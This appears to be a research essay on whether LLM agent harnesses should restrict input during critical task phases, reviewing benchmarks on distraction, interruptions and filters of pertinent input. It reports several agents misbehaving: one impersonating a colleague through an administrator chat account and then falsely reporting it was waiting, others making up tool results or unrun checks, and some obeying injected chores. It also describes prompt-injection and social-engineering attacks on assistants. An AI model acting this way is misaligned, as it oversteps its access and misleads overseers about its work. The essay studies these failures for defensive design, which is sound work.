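| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 88.1% | 49.5% | 52.3% |

Each edit is a separate call to the model, and only the documents carry over, so the distractors don't accumulate. The gap widens because damage stays in the document and later edits add to it. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the distractors after two edits, which suggests that their effect on a single edit can be too small to detect.

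This is the closest anyone has come to comparing *p*₀ and *p*₁ on realistic work, although it restricts input throughout the editing, not just during a critical phase. Over 20 edits, GPT-5.4 lost 28.5 points with the distractors and 22.2 without them, so removing them prevented only a little over a fifth of the loss.

Removing the distractors improved the three newer models' scores by 6 to 8 points and GPT-4.1's by about 3. This is some evidence against the view that better models will make restriction unnecessary. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4.1 had already damaged so much of each document that distractors could do little further harm.

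The damage was also uneven. Models often completed several pairs of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more on a single pair. These large losses account for about 80% of the damage. In a critical phase, one large loss would matter more than a slow decline, but Laban and colleagues don't report whether distractors make large losses more frequent.

Removing the distractors also shortens the input by 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length. In another experiment in the same paper, which varied the length of the document itself, every extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 3.6 points after 20 edits. The distractors lowered it by only about 0.6 points per 1,000 tokens. Unneeded text was apparently much less harmful than the same amount of text that the model had to work on. But a longer document also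 contains more that can go wrong, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

Letting the model choose what to read didn't help in a further test, where Laban and colleagues gave the four models tools to open and edit the files. GPT-5.4 opened only 16% of the distractor files, yet it scored 68.3% after 20 edits, lower than when every file was in its context from the start. The repeated tool calls roughly doubled the text it had to process. An agent that fetches its own input can therefore add more text than it avoids, though the harness was basic and a better design might do well.

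A long history may harm an agent's performance more than a few unneeded files do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes research in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of tasks in a short version but less than 10% when the same tasks came in a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the context. A longer history contains both more irrelevant text and more text overall, so it is again unclear which caused the failures.

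GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in any of these controlled comparisons, and stronger models have come out since. A repeat of the DELEGATE-52 test on a current model could add a version that replaces the distractor files with neutral filler of the same length. If the model did just as badly with the filler, length would be the likely cause, and a harness should shorten the context wherever it safely can. If it did better with the filler, the content of the distractors would matter, and sorting relevant text from irrelevant would be worth the effort.

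## Does it matter when the input arrives?

Serval put extra text before every record, and Laban and colleagues supplied their distractor files with every edit, so neither experiment shows whether the same text does more harm at one point in a task than at another. A rule for critical phases is based on the assumptions that extra text does more harm during those phases and that a person or a program can tell when one has begun.

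If a stray message at a given step raises the chance of an error by Δ*p*, and the error would do an amount of harm *C*, the message's expected harm is Δ*p* × *C*. A message can do more harm at some steps either because it is more likely to cause an error there or because the error would be worse. Limiting inputs only during critical phases could therefore be worthwhile even if agents were equally easy to distract throughout a task.

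### Three meanings of "critical"

A step may be critical because nobody can undo it, because the agent is easy to mislead at that point, or because later steps depend on it. The first two reasons apply together during a landing, when the crew is busy and has little height or time to correct a mistake. In an agent's task, each of the three reasons can apply to a different step.

Suppose the agent starts the database migration by writing a rule for which customer records to copy, and forgets to exclude deleted customers. It could fix the rule in seconds, because it hasn't copied anything yet. But every batch will follow the rule, and so will the final comparison of row counts, so the comparison won't reveal the mistake. The agent then copies 40 batches and deals with a few failures. A chance remark could easily make it lose its place while copying, but if it copies a batch twice, it can remove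 the duplicates. Finally, it deletes the backup. That decision is simple and the agent will probably get it right, but nobody can undo the deletion.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) gives similar examples of database errors. One agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, so the migration can't be undone when it fails. Another doesn't filter deleted records out of an early table, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses the table.

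Irreversible steps are the easiest to identify in advance, because a developer can go through the agent's tools and mark those that delete, pay or send. It is harder to know which steps other steps will depend on, because that becomes clear only once there is a plan, and often only in hindsight. Developers need experiments to find out where an agent is easy to mislead, and the answer may change with the model.

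Marking tools in advance also has limits, because agents do unexpected things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. A developer looking for critical steps in this task would probably have picked starting the server, not asking a question in the chat.

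The harness could instead watch for the dangerous call, such as any change to a user account. This would work well for blocking the call but less well for shielding the agent from distraction, because by the time the model requests the call, it has already read whatever misled it. To protect the decision, the harness would have to set the request aside, remove the extraneous input from the context and have the model decide again.

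### Noise early, midway and late

In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues also tested the timing of their deliberately disruptive noise. They divided each run into early, middle and late stages and added noise in one of them. They tested models from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat families. Noise in the middle stage hurt most of the models more than early or late noise did. The team calls the difference significant, but shows it in a chart and doesn't discuss its size.

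The team's possible explanation, which it hasn't tested, is that an agent reasons cautiously early on because it is still unsure of its surroundings. In the middle, it would make firmer decisions based on the context it has built up, and be more likely to accept noise as reliable information. By the late stage, it would have few choices left.

Another of their measurements partly supports it. In a sample of 50 runs, they tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors a few. Without noise, entropy fell as the run went on, as expected if the agent grows more confident. But that makes the agent most confident at the end, where noise did less harm, so confidence alone can't explain the result. The explanation also relies heavily on the claim that few choices remain in the late stage.

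Another possible explanation is that noise does the most harm at the hardest step, which tends to come in the middle of a task. In a customer-service task, for example, an agent might first identify the customer, then read the records and decide what the rules allow, and finally make the change. Deciding may be the hardest part. Noise in the late stage may also do less damage because the agent has already finished most of the work. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing tasks that have the difficult decision near the start with tasks that have it near the end.

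The result also concerns noise in general, not just off-task remarks, so we can't assume that an idle question would follow the same pattern.

If agents are easiest to mislead in the middle of a run, a sterile cockpit rule copied directly from aviation would leave that stage unprotected, because it corresponds roughly to cruise, which the FAA leaves unrestricted. But errors near the end could still be serious enough to justify protecting it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stray message raises the error rate by 10 percentage points during copying, where an error takes an hour to repair, and by 2 points at the deletion of the backup, where an error takes 160 hours to repair. The message would then add an expected 0.1 hours of work during copying and 3.2 hours at the deletion.

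### Faults that enter early

This calculation assumes that an error does its damage immediately. The faulty copying rule does its damage much later, and the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggests that such delays are common. They examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, used mostly to answer questions using tools. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

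In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 100-step run with these values, the agent would go wrong at step 18 and the failure would show at step 85. The delay is long partly because the team counts a failure as visible only when the wrong answer comes out or the run ends, so the early start is the more informative finding.

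The timing of the faults implies that shielding only the final irreversible action may come too late, because the agent may already be acting on an earlier mistake. Half of the faults had entered by the 0.18 mark, so a restriction that began any later could have prevented at most half of these failures, even if stray input had caused every one of them.

Clearing the context before the dangerous step would not reliably help either. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the faulty information and used it again. The annotation suggests that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. A fresh subagent would also follow a faulty copying rule in its contract. In 10 runs, the fault was in the handover, where a manager agent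 gave its team a garbled or different task.

Stray input probably didn't cause most of these failures. In 42% of the runs, the first fault was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in another 26% an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. However, the categories don't include distraction, so a failure caused by distraction could have been counted as a bad decision. The runs also had no human participants, so no user could interrupt with a side question.

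The last step before an irreversible action may still be a good place for a check. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but the agents acted on it in only 7. The annotation suggests that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 70 runs. Separating information flows, the measure on the team's list closest to restricting input, would have helped in only 4. The last two figures are judgments about what would have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the measures in place.

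Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the study doesn't report how often human annotators would have agreed with it. The team did compare Claude's labels with an earlier set of human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of the 88 runs. When they differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, partly because it was marking the first fault rather than the decisive one. A median based on the human labels would probably be later than 0.18.

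Many of the runs were also short. One of the two main systems typically took about nine steps, so 0.18 of the way through a run was only its second step. No run changed a shared or outside system, so the study can't show where faults enter when an agent is about to do something irreversible.

Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and others of 1,794 runs by coding agents. In that study too, the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Wang, Bai and colleagues analyzed more than 3,100 runs on tasks of increasing length and write that planning errors often arise early and become hard to undo. They used GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, which are well behind the current leading models.

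### Returning to unfinished work

An interruption may cause no immediate error but leave the agent's earlier work unfinished. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial voice agents that can listen while they speak. In 20 scenarios, a simulated user interrupted the agent while it was reading out a five-item report. In one version the user asked for a pause and later returned, and in the other they asked a follow-up question. The agents had instructions to resume the report in both cases.

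| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Information left out after a pause | Information left out after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |

The agents always answered the question, but they often failed to go back to the report. On average, they resumed properly in 74% of cases after a pause and 49% after a question. All five agents did worse after a question, though the difference was one case for Realtime 2 and two for GPT Live. Realtime 1.5 and Grok account for 18 of the 25 additional failures.

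He and colleagues suggest that a pause signals that the report will continue, while a question gives the agent something new to do. The user's return after a pause may also remind the agent to carry on, just as a cue helps people resume a task. If the agents only lack a reminder, the harness could follow each answer with a list of the items still to report, which would be less drastic than holding back the question. The experiment had no version without an interruption, so it doesn't show how much harm a pause itself does.

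Some of the missing information has a cause specific to speech. A voice agent may wrongly treat audio it has sent as delivered before the user has heard it. A text agent doesn't have this problem, so it might leave out less.

In a separate set of cases, the user made five requests and then changed the task itself while the tools were still running. Without a change, the agents delivered all the required results in 80% of cases. This fell to 68% when the user asked for one result first, 74% when the user withdrew a request and 59% when the user added one. The agents did worse after a withdrawal even though they had only four results to deliver instead of five. After an addition they had six, but the extra result explains only part of the drop. If each result were equally likely to go missing, independently of the others, the agents would have delivered all six about 77% of the time.

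After such changes, Grok and Gemini sometimes reported made-up results for tools that hadn't finished. In the migration, a similar error could lead the agent to treat the copying as complete and delete the backup.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on desktop work such as video editing and 3D design. In 21 of its 152 interactive tasks, the main difficulty was an interruption that forced the agent to change its plan. The two strongest agents tested, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, completed a smaller share of these than of the 17 tasks in which the user mainly gave feedback on a result. The team concludes that agents are better at making limited corrections than at repairing a disrupted plan. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the interruption may not explain the lower success rate.

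The groups probably also differ in timing. DeskCraft's simulated user can interrupt after a set number of steps, or wait until the agent reports that it has finished and then ask for corrections. If timing matters, an agent may cope better with a new instruction at the end of a stage than in the middle of one. In the migration, the harness could deliver messages between batches.

The interruptions in the two benchmarks would call for different treatment under a sterile cockpit rule:

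| Interruption | Does it change the task? | What happens if the harness holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pause | No, only when the agent continues | The agent keeps talking to someone who isn't listening |
| Follow-up question | No | The user waits for an answer |
| Change of priority | Yes, the order of the results | The urgent result may come too late |
| Withdrawn request | Yes | The agent does unwanted work |
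| Added request | Yes | The extra work starts later |
| New instruction in DeskCraft | Yes | The agent follows an outdated plan |

Only the follow-up question is extraneous, meaning the agent doesn't need it to finish the report. It may still concern the report, unlike an idle question about holidays. The lower success rates after real changes don't justify holding messages back, because an agent can't carry out a change it never receives. Neither benchmark compares interruptions at dangerous steps with interruptions at harmless ones.

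### Which steps to protect

A rule that has to cover the plan, the middle of the run and the final action covers almost the whole task, so the restriction no longer depends on timing. The harness can still treat the stages differently. In the migration, a person or a second model could compare the copying rule with the original request before the first batch. During copying, the harness could deliver questions between batches and restate the next batch's number. Before the deletion, it could hold back nonessential messages and run a check that doesn't rely on the agent's copying rule.

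Restricting input is hardest to justify during planning, even though a mistake there can affect everything that follows. The agent is still learning what the task requires, so neither it nor the harness can be sure which inputs to leave out. A colleague's complaint that deleted customers keep getting newsletters might seem irrelevant, but it could remind the agent to exclude those customers from the copying rule.

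## How pertinent input can be defined for a model

A harness that holds messages back needs a way to distinguish a useful remark, such as the complaint about newsletters, from idle chat. Defining pertinent input as whatever the agent needs to act correctly states the aim but doesn't give the harness a criterion it can check. At least six tests could provide one, and most of them come from work on security, privacy or planning.

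### Judging by list or by source

The simplest method is for the designer to list in advance what may enter a critical phase, as an airline's manual does for its crews, and for the harness to block everything else. Ordinary software can apply the list without understanding the messages, so clever wording can't get a message through.

A list covers only what its designer foresaw. A list that names replica alerts lets in the warning about lag but keeps out a warning that the disk is nearly full. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) rejected look-up tables for a similar problem, deciding which personal data an assistant may share, because new kinds of data and new situations keep appearing. Even their small test set needed 208 entries, one for each combination of 26 facts about a person and eight tasks. Six of the facts, such as the social security number, were never appropriate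 to share, and the other 20 were appropriate only for some tasks.

The harness can also use the sender's rank to define pertinent input, treating an instruction as pertinent unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranking source. Like training a model to rank instructions, this rule blocks the attacker's line in the support ticket but lets the holiday question through, because the question doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking instruction.

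A ranking of sources also fails when the agent needs an instruction from a low-ranking source. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks to test this. They moved a necessary detail from the user's request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment. They then put an unrelated instruction next to it, such as one to create a marker file. Both come from the same source, so ranking sources can't separate them. When the team tried six defenses against prompt injection, the agents obeyed fewer of the unrelated instructions but often missed the necessary details too.

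### Contribution to the user's goal

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, propose asking what an instruction is for. Let *e* be an instruction that comes from a tool or from the agent's own plan, and let *T* be the set of instructions the user has given. They call *e* aligned if it helps to achieve at least one of the user's instructions, given the conversation so far:

*e* is aligned if ContributesTo(*e*, *t*) is true for some *t* in *T*

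Their system, Task Shield, applies this test to every message:

1. A language model extracts all the instructions in the message, including implied ones.
2. If the message comes from the user, the system adds these instructions to *T* and checks nothing further.
3. Otherwise, the model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each of the user's goals, and the system adds up the scores.
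4. If the total is zero, the instruction is misaligned. The system blocks a misaligned tool call. If the instruction came from a tool, the agent still receives the text, along with a warning and a reminder of the user's goals.

The graded scores allow for preparatory steps. If the user wants a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high even though it books nothing. Instructions from a tool can also pass the test when the user has delegated the choice. If a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", then "Pay electricity bill" is a legitimate instruction even though it comes from the to-do app. But if an attacker can add an item to that list, that item would presumably pass too.

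On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, the most effective attack succeeded against GPT-4o, now an old model, in 47.7% of cases without Task Shield and 2.1% with it. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 69.1% of the tasks without the shield and 73.2% with it. The team ran each task only once, so the small gain may be due to chance, but the shield doesn't seem to have obstructed ordinary work.

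Task Shield would do much less for a sterile cockpit rule. The holiday question comes from the user, so Task Shield adds it to the list of goals and then counts any tool call that helps answer it as aligned. The test also covers only instructions, so a statement such as "the replica is lagging" gets no score unless the model reads it as an implied order to slow down. Flagged text stays in the context, where it can still distract the agent.

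### Effect on the correct action

A more direct test is to imagine the input gone and ask whether the correct action would change. Let *A*\* be the correct next action, *X* the input and *R* the rest of what the agent has. The input is extraneous if, for every possible action *a*,

P(*A*\* = *a* | *X*, *R*) = P(*A*\* = *a* | *R*)

Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that someone who already had *R* would learn nothing from *X* about the correct action. The formula applies to a channel and everything it might carry, while the thought experiment applies to a single message. If the replica's monitor reports "normal" every minute, the harness could drop any one of these reports without changing the correct action, but it can't close the channel, because the next report may be different.

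Whether an input is extraneous depends on what else is in the context. If two alerts report the same lag, each is extraneous while the other is present. A filter that tests both against the full context before removing either would drop both and lose the warning, so it has to test the remaining inputs again after each removal.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this dependence exactly. They built 43 planning tasks in which the agent's records lack some facts that a person knows, and used optimization software to calculate how much each fact matters. The loss of a plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1, which is also the loss of a plan that can't be carried out. The value of a fact is its regret:

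Δ = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it holds)

Δ is the loss that even the safest plan may incur when the planner doesn't know the fact. If Δ is zero, the same plan is best either way, so the planner doesn't need the fact.

One task is to plan rides for two vehicles:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other hidden facts |
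|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The two return times are worded almost identically, but only the one for vehicle 1 affects the plan, so a filter based on wording or topic couldn't distinguish them. The ride limit doesn't matter until the agent knows the other facts, so a filter that tested it before then would discard it.

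Bad news can also be extraneous. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the factory has no reason to do anything differently.

All this concerns the correct action, which may not be what the model does. The two can come apart in the migration:

| | The input changes what the agent does | The input doesn't change what the agent does |
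|---|---|---|
| **It changes the correct action** | The agent slows down when the replica lags | The agent reads the alert and copies at full speed |
| **It doesn't change the correct action** | The agent follows the old TODO comment | The agent answers the holiday question and copies the next batch |

Some security tools measure how much an input affects the agent's behavior. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes deleting one passage at a time to see how much the model's output changes. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes checking whether a tool call follows from the user's task or was caused by untrusted text. These measurements help catch attacks because a successful injection must have a large effect. But a warning that the agent rightly heeds may have an equally large effect, so the harness can't use the size of the effect alone to decide what to keep out.

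The removal test can also misclassify useful repetition. In Serval's counting experiment, a reminder of the true count at every step prevented all the errors, although a perfect reader could have worked out the count from the records. The correct action was the same with or without the reminder, so the reminder was extraneous by this test. If pertinent input is instead defined as what the agent needs to act correctly, the reminder was pertinent for a small model but might not be for a stronger one. The definition therefore has to refer to a particular model as well as to the task.

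### Value of information

The removal test gives a yes or no, so a fact that saves a minute counts the same as one that saves the database. Decision theorists use the value of information to take the stakes into account:

VoI(*X*) = E[ max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *X*, *R*) ] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *R*)

Here *U* is how good the outcome is. The first term is the expected *U* from choosing the best action after reading the input, averaged over what the input might contain. The second is the expected *U* from choosing without reading it. A harness would admit the input if its value exceeded the losses from admitting it, including the expected harm from distraction, Δ*p* × *C*.

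Suppose a status report on the replica arrives during copying, and the harness doesn't yet know what it contains. To use invented numbers, there is a 2% chance that the replica is lagging badly, and if it is, copying at full speed causes 40 hours of repairs. Pausing the copying prevents this but always delays the work by an hour.

- Without the report, copying on costs an expected 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 hours and pausing costs 1 hour, so it is better to copy on.
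- With an accurate report, the agent pauses only when the replica is lagging, for an expected cost of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 hours.
- The report is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 hours.

If reading the report raises the chance of a 160-hour mistake by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.16 hours, and the harness should let the report in. The holiday question has no value for the migration, so it fails the test if reading it causes any expected loss.

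The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the developer estimates the chance of serious lag at 0.1% instead of 2%, the report is worth only 0.039 hours and the harness should keep it out. A danger that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the calculation, so a report about it would seem worthless.

Researchers have mainly used the formula to decide when an agent should ask a question. In Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Value of Information*, the agent weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort required of the user. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts separate penalties for asking the question and for answering it.

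*Decision-Aware Memory Cards* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to what a harness would need. The system scores each candidate passage by whether it would change the agent's next action or expected success, minus a penalty for length. Outside a simulator, it has to estimate these effects, for example by asking a language model.

### Norms of information flow

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which information may flow wherever the norms of the situation allow it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things that must all fit those norms: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient's list of medications may go to her doctor in confidence, but not to a restaurant where she is booking a table.

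Bagdasarian and colleagues' system, AirGapAgent, applies the theory to a personal assistant that communicates with outsiders on the user's behalf. One model, the minimizer, reads the user's task and personal data and selects the data the task requires. Another model talks to the outsider and receives only that selection. The outsider's messages never reach the minimizer, so they can't influence what it selects. If the outsider needs more information, as a doctor might, the system can ask the user.

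To test this, the team had outsiders invent reasons for wanting private data. One claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. With such stories, the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra assistant fell from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent still protected 97%.

The minimizer was designed for privacy, but it is close to what a sterile cockpit rule needs because it cuts the agent's input before the risky part begins. However, it cuts too much: when outsiders asked ordinary questions, the assistant gave 98.9% of the appropriate answers with all the data in its context and 88.7% with the minimizer's selection.

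Norms can cover orders and warnings as well as personal data. In the migration, a customer's ticket may properly report missing records but not order the deletion of a table. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) takes this view of attacks but points out that an attacker who misrepresents the situation can make the wrong action look appropriate. People also disagree about norms and often leave them unstated. When Gemini Ultra labeled the test data for AirGapAgent, it marked it appropriate for a job applicant to share vacation preferences with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts.

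### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the six tests to the five inputs from the migration. "Yes" means that the test counts the input as pertinent.

| Test | Holiday question | Old TODO comment | Ticket | Replica alert | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Only if listed | Yes, if the script is listed | All of it or none | Only if listed | Only if listed |
| Source | Yes, it comes from the user | Not as an instruction | Failed records as information, attacker's line no | As information, not as an order to pause | Yes |
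| Contribution to the goal | Yes, it becomes a goal | Possibly, since it concerns the copying | Failed records get no score, attacker's line no | No score unless it reads as an instruction | Yes, but the old goal remains |
| Effect on the correct action | No | No | Failed records yes, attacker's line no | Yes | Yes, if "correct" means what the user now wants |
| Value of information | No | No | Failed records yes, attacker's line no | Yes, if lag seems likely enough | Depends on how far the calculation trusts the user |
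| Norms | Probably not during the copying | Unclear | Failed records yes, attacker's line no | Yes | Yes |

The tests based on the correct action and on value give sensible results for the TODO comment only because we already know it is obsolete. Google's agents sometimes had to search years of history to establish that.

The tests differ most clearly on the replica alert. The alert gives no order, comes from a low-ranking source and doesn't mention the user's goal, yet the agent should slow down when it arrives. Applying a test that reliably admits the alert requires knowing what a replica is and what copying at full speed would do to it. Software can apply a list or a ranking of sources without that knowledge, but the alert will get through only if somebody anticipated it.

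Task Shield and the value-of-information test can both mishandle a user's order to stop. Task Shield's published procedure only adds to the user's goals, so after "stop" the migration is still on the list and the next batch still contributes to a goal. The system would block that batch only if the scoring model took the new order into account on its own. The value-of-information test treats "stop" as evidence about whether stopping is a good idea. An agent that is very confident the migration is going well might calculate that this evidence couldn't change its decision and so has no value. But a user's power to stop an agent matters most when the agent is confident and wrong. It makes more sense to exempt "stop" from every test of pertinence and have the harness carry it out directly.

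### The judge has to know the task

A judge that applies the removal test has to work out the correct action both with and without the input. A judge that can do this could give the agent the correct action directly, which would make the filter unnecessary. Tang and colleagues could label their facts because they had a complete mathematical model of each task and software to solve it. A developer with such a model of the migration could use it to find the correct actions and would have little need for an agent.

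Recognizing that an input might matter is easier than knowing what to do about it, so the definition isn't entirely circular. A receptionist can put an urgent call through to a doctor without making the diagnosis, but she has to know roughly what the doctor does. The same seems to hold for models. When Bagdasarian and colleagues told the minimizer only the general area of a task, such as "recommend", instead of the specific task, such as finding a movie to watch tonight, the share of private facts it withheld fell from 89.6% to 56.9%.

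The judge also has to read the input, so a text that could mislead the agent might mislead the judge instead. Jia and colleagues admit that an attacker could adapt to Task Shield this way. AirGapAgent's minimizer avoids the danger by selecting material before the outsider has written anything. That works for material that already exists when the critical phase begins, but an alert that arrives halfway through needs a judge that reads it. As in the map-reduce pattern, the harness can limit the damage by letting the judge answer only "pass" or "hold", though a hostile message could still mislead the judge into passing it or perhaps into holding a real warning.

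### Who should judge

The designer, a second model or the agent itself could judge which inputs are pertinent. The designer can decide in advance, and no later message can change that decision. But the designer knows the least about the particular run, and nobody seems to have measured how often designers' lists leave out an input the agent turns out to need.

A second model can read messages that the designer never imagined, and its errors are easier to measure. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares prompt-injection detectors and reports false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool results. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A developer therefore has to test a filter on the kind of text it will process in use. These rates don't count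 missed attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0%.

Checks on the agent's steps seem to do better than the worst of these detectors. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports a check that compares each step with the user's intent. In 100 runs without an attack, the check flagged 38 of 394 steps. On review, 25 were real departures from the task and 13 were false alarms, or 3.5% of the legitimate steps. If false alarms occurred independently, a run of 20 legitimate steps would have about an even chance of at least one.

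The agent itself knows the most about its current plan, but by the time it judges a message, the message is already in its context. Agents' ability to ignore what they shouldn't follow also varies widely. Mavali and colleagues tested ten models on the tasks that put a necessary detail beside an unrelated instruction. They multiplied the share of cases in which an agent solved the task after seeing the detail by the share in which it ignored the unrelated instruction:

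| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the necessary detail | Ignored the unrelated instruction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at the original tasks, so general ability doesn't explain the gap between their combined scores. Agents that failed usually completed the user's task but also did the unrelated chore. The chores were designed not to interfere with the task, so the low scores don't mean that the agents did the task badly. Still, an agent that does unrelated chores is a poor judge of what belongs in a critical phase. Both companies have since released newer models.

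Models do no better with workplace norms. *CI-Work* (2026) reports that agents violated privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Models that shared more of the information a task required also tended to leak more information they should have withheld.

People may be better judges, at least with hindsight. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators marked which of a computer-using agent's actions departed from its task. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they were judging actions, and they could see the screen after each one. A person deciding whether to pass on a message doesn't know what the agent will do with it.

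The job of judging which inputs are pertinent could be divided. The designer would list the known alarms and the commands that the harness carries out directly, and a second model would sort everything else into "pass", "hold" and "ask a person". Before the critical phase, the agent could list the facts that would make it change its plan, so that the second model could look for them. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the agent's list would probably have gaps. When Tang and colleagues tested four models on the planning tasks, where agents had to ask for what they needed, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

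## What is gained and lost when input is cut

Whoever decides which inputs are relevant will sometimes withhold something the agent needs. A restriction can still be worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Several teams have measured the effects of changing what an agent sees, but none limited the change to a critical phase.

### Hiding a model's earlier answers

Evidence of one clear gain comes from a task that needs almost no memory. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

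The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. The team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then checked whether the model correctly added the next number to its last total, so that old mistakes didn't count twice. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a clean record, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

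The team then gave Google's Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it received, the longer it kept going without a mistake. It didn't need the older turns because the latest total contains everything relevant from them. In the database migration, by contrast, an agent given only its last few batches would have no record that batch 12 had failed and still needed copying.

Hiding old mistakes may also do little for an agent that reasons before each step. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of wrong answers as with a clean one. Reasoning isn't a general protection, though, since the reasoning models in AgentNoiseBench often built plausible arguments on misleading text.

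A small drop in the error rate can make a big difference over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps after which its chance of a flawless run falls to one half is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*q*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, the figure is about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage. In a critical phase of ten steps, the same improvement only raises the chance of a flawless run from 90.4% to 95.1%. A restriction that covers just those ten steps prevents far fewer errors than one that covers the whole task, so it is worth having mainly if those errors are unusually serious.

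### Better answers and lower costs

In more realistic tasks, it is harder to tell how much of an improvement comes from cutting input. Wan and colleagues tested COMPASS, which gives the main agent a short brief instead of its full history, on three sets of questions: BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web), GAIA (general assistant tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The table gives the share of correct answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

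| Version of the agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing only | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Plus a tool for reviewing its reasoning | 26.4% | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| Plus a tool for keeping the most relevant context | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
| Full COMPASS | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

The full system scored 9 to 19 points higher than the basic agent. Adding the context tool to the review tool raised scores by only 1.5 to 7.8 points, and by 2.3 to 4.2 points with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the improvement came from reviewing the work and dividing it among several models.

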